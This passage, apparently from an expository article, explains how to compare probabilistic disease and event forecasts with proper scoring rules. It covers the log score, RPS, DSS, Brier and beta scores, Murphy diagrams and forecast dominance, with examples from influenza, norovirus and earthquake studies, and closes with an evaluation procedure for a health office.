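| surveillance | Poisson or negative binomial parameters | exact | sum, cut off far in the tail | exact |
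| scoringRules | parameters of these and other distributions | exact | exact | exact |
| scoringRules, scoringutils | draws | kernel density estimate | uncorrected formula | sample mean and variance |
| scoringutils | quantiles | none | WIS as an approximation | none |

Meyer and Paul's functions in the surveillance package stop the RPS sum 40 standard deviations above the mean, or at the observed count if that is higher, and warn the user if the truncated sum is not precise enough. For binned forecasts, scoringRules has a function that computes the RPS from category probabilities. According to the release notes on R-universe (2026), scoringutils has accepted ordered categories since version 2.1.0.

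Simulated counts need the most care. Version 1 of scoringutils did not compute the log score for them, but version 2.1.2 computes it by default for all forecasts given as draws, including counts (source code in *R/class-forecast-sample.R*). However, in the package's documentation, *Scoring rules in scoringutils*, Bosse (2026) advises against using the log score for discrete forecasts because it relies on a kernel density estimate.

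Converting draws to quantiles and scoring them with the WIS avoids estimating a density, but quantiles estimated from few draws are biased in the tails. According to later notes on R-universe, scoringutils through version 2.2.0 could also return wrong quantiles without a warning if the user requested levels that were not symmetric around 50%. A health office that wants log scores for counts should ask forecasters in advance for the probability of each count or for the simulated parameters of their models.

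## Choosing one score in advance or reporting several

If forecasters submit a probability for every count, a health office can compute the log score, the RPS and the DSS, and has to decide whether to publish one ranking or three. Held and Meyer recommend evaluating several scores "to obtain a more robust comparison of predictive performance". Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen advise always using a combination, after finding that the CRPS ranked forecasters incorrectly on 1,000 cases while the log score ranked them correctly. They think the log score is good for checking whether a distribution fits the data, and the CRPS for comparing forecasts that follow no standard distribution.

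The case for several scores is stronger for joint forecasts. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen cite a comparison by Scheuerer and Hamill, who recommend using multiple scores because each has a different weakness. The variogram score, which is based on the differences between pairs of quantities, usually detects wrong correlations but is not strictly proper. The energy score is more sensitive to errors in the mean. The DSS works well for normal forecasts but poorly with few draws.

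Maynard and colleagues prefer to limit the number of scores and specify them before the results are known. Held and Meyer's two studies illustrate what a second score adds.

### Thirty-week forecasts of Swiss influenza

At the start of December in each of four seasons, Held and Meyer forecast the weekly counts of influenza-like illness for the next 30 weeks. They fitted four models, including arima and glarma, the time series model and the count model from the one-week comparison. The third, hhh4, is a negative binomial model that splits the expected count into a seasonal part and a part that depends on the previous week's cases. The fourth, prophet, is Facebook's forecasting tool. For reference, they also fitted a log-normal distribution to the counts from the same calendar week in earlier years.

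| Model | RMSE | DSS | Log score | DSS converted to a log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical averages | 6,527 | 15.99 | 8.86 | 8.91 |
| hhh4 | 8,749 | 16.13 | 9.25 | 8.98 |
| arima | 8,471 | 16.43 | 8.88 | 9.13 |
| prophet | 7,627 | 16.44 | 8.91 | 9.14 |
| glarma | 5,558 | 19.61 | 9.12 | 10.72 |

Of the four fitted models, hhh4 has the best DSS and the worst log score. The other three rank in the same order under both scores (arima, prophet, glarma). The historical averages beat all four models on both scores, so an office that wanted to know whether any of these models was worth running for a whole season would get the same answer from either score.

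The last column helps explain the disagreement. For a normal forecast, the log score is half the DSS plus 0.92, so the column gives the log score that a normal distribution with the same means and variances would have received. The difference between the last two columns is the effect of the distribution's shape. Glarma's actual log score is 1.60 better than the converted one because of its inflated variance, while hhh4's is 0.27 worse.

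Either hhh4's distribution had the wrong shape or its log score was badly estimated. Held and Meyer calculated the long-term scores of hhh4 and glarma from 1,000 simulations, and these two models have the worst log scores in the table. Log scores estimated from simulations can be inaccurate in the tails, so the estimate may explain part of hhh4's poor result.

The log score and DSS rank the models much more similarly for the one-week forecasts, which cover 213 weeks. Hhh4 has the best DSS (13.58, with glarma at 13.59) and ties with glarma for the best log score (7.71). For these two models the converted DSS equals the log score to two decimal places, so the DSS gives the office no additional information. The rankings reverse only at the bottom, where prophet has a slightly better log score than the historical averages (8.03 against 8.06) but a slightly worse DSS (15.00 against 14.90).

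### Norovirus in Berlin

Held and Meyer's second study forecasts weekly norovirus cases in six age groups in Berlin. They fitted four versions of hhh4 to four seasons and made one-week-ahead forecasts for the fifth season, which gives 6 × 52 = 312 forecasts per version. The versions differ in how age groups infect one another. One uses contact rates from a German survey, and another adjusts those rates by a power estimated from the data. In the third, everyone mixes equally, and in the fourth, nobody mixes outside their own age group.

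| Contact between age groups | AIC, first four seasons | DSS, fifth season | Log score, fifth season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, power-adjusted | 6,035 | 3.012 | 2.391 |
| Survey | 6,051 | 3.031 | 2.399 |
| None | 6,055 | 3.003 | 2.385 |
| Equal | 6,132 | 3.093 | 2.420 |

The four models rank in the same order under the DSS and the log score, with the no-mixing model first. But the power-adjusted model was best by AIC, a standard criterion for choosing a model from the data used to fit it.

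AIC is twice the sum of the model's total log score on the fitted data and its number of parameters. The disagreement therefore comes from using different seasons, not different kinds of score. Held and Meyer show this by fitting the models to all five seasons and splitting the log-likelihood by season. The power-adjusted model's log-likelihood is higher than the no-mixing model's by 5.9, 4.2, 0.4 and 0.03 in the first four seasons, and lower by 1.2 in the fifth, which was the test season.

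The agreement between the two scores is weaker evidence than it seems. Both use the same 312 outcomes, so an unusual season would distort both. The DSS also adds little independent information here, because on the log scale it is between 0.03 and 0.05 above the log score for every model. The no-mixing model's total lead in log score is about 1.9, which is modest for a whole year of data. A lead of that size means the model gave the observed counts a probability between five and nine times higher.

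Held and Meyer also made joint forecasts for the whole season and reported the DSS together with the log determinant sharpness. For the total number of cases in each age group, the equal-mixing model gave the sharpest forecasts (3.39, against 3.74 for the no-mixing model) but had the worst DSS (4.21 against 4.07), because its forecast barely covered the observed count among people over 65. A naive forecast from a distribution fitted to the sizes of the four earlier seasons scored 4.08, better than two of the four models. Reporting the sharpness with the DSS was useful because it showed why the equal-mixing model scored badly.

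### A study with all three scores

Held and Meyer describe the RPS as an attractive alternative to the log score, but neither of their studies computes it. Bansal, Krueger and Graham (2020), in *Fast Bayesian Estimation of Spatial Count Data Models*, report all three scores for counts of young pedestrians injured in traffic between 2005 and 2014 in 603 census tracts of the Bronx and Manhattan. They fitted one negative binomial model in two ways, by a simulation that took 136 minutes and by an approximation that took three.

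The faster method did slightly better on all three scores. Its total log score was 1,832.5 against 1,846.3, and its total Dawid-Sebastiani score was 2,720 against 2,762. The 95% intervals for the log score, 1,771 to 1,856 and 1,785 to 1,878, largely overlap. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the two methods fit equally well.

Using several scores is sensible here, but this is an easy case. Both methods estimate the same model, so the two sets of distributions are nearly identical, which leaves little room for the scores to disagree. Bansal and colleagues also computed the scores on the data they used for estimation, so the scores are weak evidence of how well either method would forecast new injuries.

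### What a disagreement shows

Under a proper score, no forecast does better in expectation than the true distribution, meaning the correct distribution given everything that either forecaster knew. So if F beats G on the log score, G beats F on the RPS, and both gaps are too large to be chance, neither F nor G is the true distribution.

If the scores disagree over a long enough record, the office can conclude that neither forecast is true. It could not learn this from a single score, which would always rank one forecast first. The record in which the RPS ranked forecast A first and the other two scores ranked B first covered only six weeks, so either forecast could still have been true.

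In *Forecasting Flu Activity in the United States* (Lu and Meyer, 2020), the log score and the Dawid-Sebastiani score favoured different models, but the disagreement was inconclusive. The paper forecasts the share of US doctor visits due to influenza-like illness, one to four weeks ahead, over four test seasons. A regression model with four weeks of memory had the best mean log score, while KCDE, a method that builds its forecast from similar weeks in the past, had the best mean Dawid-Sebastiani score.

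Lu and Meyer then ran a permutation test on the log scores. The test randomly swaps the two models' scores within each week, many times, and counts how often the mean difference is at least as large as the observed one. They found no evidence of a difference between the two models. When two models are about equally good, one would expect different scores to favor different models.

### What an agreement shows

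If all three scores rank forecast F first, the result does not depend on the log score's heavy penalties for small probabilities, the units of the RPS, or the DSS ignoring everything but the mean and variance. This agreement does not show that F is the true distribution or that it is better for every purpose.

For example, suppose the true distribution of weekly cases is A, the Poisson distribution with mean 5. One forecaster issues a Poisson distribution with mean 5.5, and another issues a negative binomial distribution with mean 4 and variance 6. The table gives the divergences, so lower is better.

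| Score | Poisson, mean 5.5 | Negative binomial, mean 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| RPS | 0.031 | 0.152 |
| DSS | 0.050 | 0.182 |
| Brier score for "10 or more cases" | 0.00048 | 0.00002 |

All three scores favor the first forecaster by wide margins. But the Brier score for 10 or more cases in a week, which is also proper, favors the second. The true probability of such a week is 3.2%. The first forecaster says 5.4% and the second says 2.7%. A hospital that only wants to know whether to hold beds free for such a week would do better with the second forecaster.

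The two forecasters were wrong about different ranges of case counts. The second put far too much probability on weeks with 0 to 3 cases, an error that all three scores penalized but that doesn't matter to the hospital.

If the forecasts are close to normal, the DSS and the log score give nearly the same information, so reporting both adds little. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) compared, across many data sets, models that predict one column of a table from the others. It found that scores based on the density at the outcome correlated more with one another than with scores based on distance. On that evidence, adding the RPS to the log score is more useful than adding another density-based score.

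### Forecast dominance

To show that one forecast is better than another for every purpose, one would have to compare them under every proper score. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) defines forecast dominance relative to a class of proper scores. Forecast F dominates forecast G if F's expected penalty is no higher than G's under every score in the class. A forecast that dominates another relative to all proper scores is at least as good for any decision based on it.

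For a yes-or-no event, we can check whether forecast F scores at least as well as forecast G under every proper score, because these scores differ only in how they weight users with different cost-loss ratios. F dominates G if no user does worse with F than with G, whatever her ratio.

Suppose again that an outbreak has a true probability of 10%. A forecast of 1% leads users with ratios between 1% and 10% to go unprotected when they should protect themselves. A forecast of 5% misleads only those with ratios between 5% and 10%, so it dominates the forecast of 1%. A forecast of 22% leads users with ratios between 10% and 22% to protect themselves needlessly. Neither 1% nor 22% dominates the other, which is why the Brier and log scores could rank them in opposite orders.

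With real data, the true probabilities are unknown, so the evaluator uses average losses instead. For each ratio c, a user loses c if she paid for protection and the event did not happen, and 1 − c if she went unprotected and it did. Ehm and colleagues plot the average loss against the ratio and call the plot a Murphy diagram. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster's average is at least as good under every proper score for the event. If the curves cross, the diagram shows which forecaster each user should prefer. Ehm and colleagues also derive similar diagrams for forecasts of a mean or a quantile.

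No such short list of scores to check exists for full distributions. Ehm and colleagues say that checking every proper score is generally not feasible, and they agree with Patton that real forecasts seldom meet the conditions that guarantee dominance. The log score, the RPS and the DSS belong to an infinite family of proper scores, and no theorem guarantees that a forecast that beats another on these three also beats it on the rest.

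Brehmer and colleagues applied the idea to earthquakes in Italy. On each of 5,514 days, five models forecast the expected number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more over the next seven days in each of 8,993 grid cells. Under the squared error, LM, one of three basic models, scored best (0.8407, against 0.8421 for LRWA, a weighted average of all three). Under the Poisson score, x − y · ln x for a forecast of x earthquakes when y occur, LRWA scored best (2.69 against 2.71).

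The Murphy diagram explained the swap. Its horizontal axis is a decision threshold, the cost of a precaution such as an evacuation divided by its benefit per earthquake. LM did best at the higher thresholds, and LRWA did well at all of them. Each of the five models was best at some threshold, so none dominated the others.

### Matching the score to the cost of errors

If no forecast dominates, the ranking depends on how the score weights different thresholds. Brehmer and colleagues based their choice on what the forecasts are used for, which does not depend on which model wins. The squared error weights all thresholds equally, while the Poisson score weights a threshold θ by 1/θ, so small thresholds count most. Brehmer and colleagues consider the Poisson score more relevant because the expected number of damaging earthquakes in any week is tiny, and people have to decide about precautions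 at very small thresholds.

Merkle and Steyvers make the general case for choosing this way in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*. They used forecasts of world events, such as changes of leader and new conflicts, made by members of the public on a website. Researchers had often reported that the choice among popular scores hardly affects how forecasters rank. Merkle and Steyvers thought this was because those researchers had tried only a few scores.

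They worked with the beta family, which has two parameters, α and β, and gives users with cost-loss ratio c the weight

c^(α−1) · (1 − c)^(β−1).

Setting both parameters to 0 gives the log score, and setting both to 1 gives the Brier score, up to a constant factor. With α = 9 and β = 3, the weight peaks at a ratio of 80%, so the score mostly reflects how well the forecasts serve users whose cost of acting is high relative to the loss it would prevent.

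Ten forecasters had all answered the same 21 yes-or-no questions. The table gives the ranks of five of them.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Log score | Beta score (9, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

Forecaster 1 tended to give extreme probabilities, and the log score heavily penalized the ones that were wrong. Across all ten forecasters, the rank correlation was 0.15 between the Brier and log scores, 0.31 between the log and beta scores, and 0.81 between the Brier and beta scores. Even with that last correlation, the best forecaster under the beta score ranked sixth under the Brier score. With ten people and 21 questions, some of the disagreement between rankings is noise. Merkle and Steyvers partly acknowledge this when they say that correlations might vary less with more forecasters.

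Their second test is larger and raises more doubt about the advice to report several scores. They compared 624 forecasters with the average forecast of the crowd. Under the Brier score, the average beat 519 of them, or 83%, an apparently clear case of the wisdom of crowds. Under a beta score with α = 0.4 and β = 3.45, it beat only 333, or 53%. That score mostly concerns users with low cost-loss ratios, for whom a missed event is much worse than a false alarm. The average forecast was good at predicting no change, but it gave too little probability to the changes that occurred.

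An evaluator who reported only the Brier and log scores would have missed this. Merkle and Steyvers report that the crowd's advantage stayed just above 80% for all the scores they tried with α = β, a condition both of these scores meet. The two would have agreed, so the result would have looked robust, although it depended on treating misses and false alarms alike.

Merkle and Steyvers recommend first fixing the ratio α/(α + β), which expresses how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. When the ratio was between about 0.2 and 0.8, the remaining choice made little difference to the rankings, but it made more at extreme values. This matters for disease forecasts, because the hospital that pays 1 to avoid a loss of 500 has a ratio of 0.002. They also warn that some scores in the family, although strictly proper, are nearly flat over long stretches, so forecasts of 50% and 85% can receive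 practically the same score.

The advice works best when someone can state the costs. A hospital may be able to, but a national health office publishes forecasts for hospitals, schools, drug companies and journalists, whose costs differ. Merkle and Steyvers acknowledge this difficulty and suggest that an evaluator who doesn't need to choose a single score can plot the results across a family of scores. For a public forecast, this seems better than choosing a score to suit an invented average user.

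### Rankings that change with a parameter

The same problem arises with forecasts of a number. Landsgesell and colleagues use the energy score with a parameter β between 0 and 2,

E|X − y|^β − ½ E|X − X′|^β,

where X and X′ are again independent draws from the forecast. This is the CRPS at β = 1 and the squared error of the mean at β = 2.

In one invented example, five models each give single-value forecasts of the curve sin(x) for x between −3 and 3. One model is too high by 0.1 everywhere. Another is right except between −0.2 and 0.2, where it is too high by 2. For single-value forecasts, the score is the size of the error raised to the power β. At β = 0.2, the average penalty is about 0.63 for the model with the small constant error and 0.08 for the model with the rare large error. At β = 2, the penalties are 0.01 and 0.27. The model with the rare large error ranks first of the five at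 β = 0.2 and fourth at β = 2.

The example is artificial, since the outcomes have no randomness and none of the models gives a real distribution. It shows that the ranking can flip, but not how often this happens in practice. A larger β penalizes rare large misses more heavily, so choosing β means deciding how much they should count relative to smaller, more frequent ones. Landsgesell and colleagues say that the score should fit the decision, but admit that choosing one remains a hard problem.

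In their experiments with real data, they trained copies of one model to minimise different scores and then ranked the copies under each score. A copy trained on a given score did not reliably come first on it. The copy trained with β = 0.5 was among the best at every value of β they tested. So a developer who knows which score the evaluator will use should still try training with several scores.

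### The risk of picking the favourable score

Maynard and colleagues ask whether presenting many scores makes a case more persuasive. They write from the perspective of forecasters, who are often asked to show their results under various scores. Their worry about misleading scores is partly about improper ones, but the demand that researchers specify scores before seeing the results applies to proper scores too.

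Suppose two models are equally good, and a researcher tests the difference between them at the 5% level under three scores. If the tests were independent, at least one would come out significant 14% of the time. Scores computed from the same weeks are correlated, so the true figure is lower, but still above 5%. A parameter such as β further increases the risk of a false positive, because each value gives another score to try.

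Choosing which weeks to score gives researchers a similar freedom. Lu and Meyer forecast when each flu season would peak. KCDE had the best mean log score over all weeks, but a time series model had the best over the weeks before the peak, which matter more to health officials. They published both results. Either one would have been accurate on its own, but publishing only one would have affected which model readers thought was best.

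Reporting every score removes much of this danger, because readers can see the ones on which the model did worse. The researcher still decides which result goes into the abstract, though, unless one primary score was named beforehand.

Another reason to announce the score early, unrelated to honesty, is that a forecaster who cannot submit exactly what she believes may have a different best report under each score, so she needs to know which one will be used. Forecasting tournaments therefore fix a single score for everyone.

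### A procedure for the evaluator

The two pieces of advice are compatible if one score determines the ranking and the others help to explain it. For the health office, this could work as follows.

1. Before any outcome is known, name a primary score and write down the reason for it. The reason should be about the use of the forecasts. An office that plans staffing, where being off by two cases is nearly harmless, might name the RPS. An office that most fears a forecast that all but rules out an outbreak might name the log score. If only one threshold matters, the Brier score at that threshold is better than any of the three.
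2. List the secondary scores at the same time, and publish all of them. Choose scores that can disagree with the primary one.
3. If the rankings differ, find the weeks that cause the difference. Sort the weeks by the gap between the two forecasters under each score and look at the largest gaps.
4. Give an interval for each difference in mean score, and treat a ranking as unsettled if the interval includes zero.

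Evaluators skip step 3 most often, but it can be the most informative because it can reveal patterns that are not visible in a mean score. Held and Meyer plotted the scores week by week and found that prophet's DSS in the 2015/16 season was about twice that of the other models. Prophet had forecast too few cases at the end of the epidemic, with too little uncertainty. Brehmer and colleagues plotted daily differences between the earthquake models. LM generally did worst in periods without an earthquake and often did best in periods with one, because it issued the highest forecasts.

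Step 4 often weakens the result. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen, who recommend bootstrap intervals, found that many differences were not significant even with 1 million cases. In the earthquake study, LRWA's lead over LM under the Poisson score had a p-value of 0.12, so the data do not settle which of the two should rank first.

If the office had named the log score as primary for the Swiss 30-week forecasts, it would report that the historical averages came first on that score and also on the DSS. It would add that arima was the best fitted model on the log score and hhh4 on the DSS, and that hhh4's log score is based on simulations. It could say little more, because the 120 weekly scores come from only four seasons. A forecast that misses the start of an epidemic is wrong for weeks, so the office would have to resample whole seasons to get an interval that accounts for this. Four seasons can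 be drawn with replacement in only 35 different combinations, so the interval would be very rough, and the order of the fitted models would remain uncertain until the office had more winters to score.
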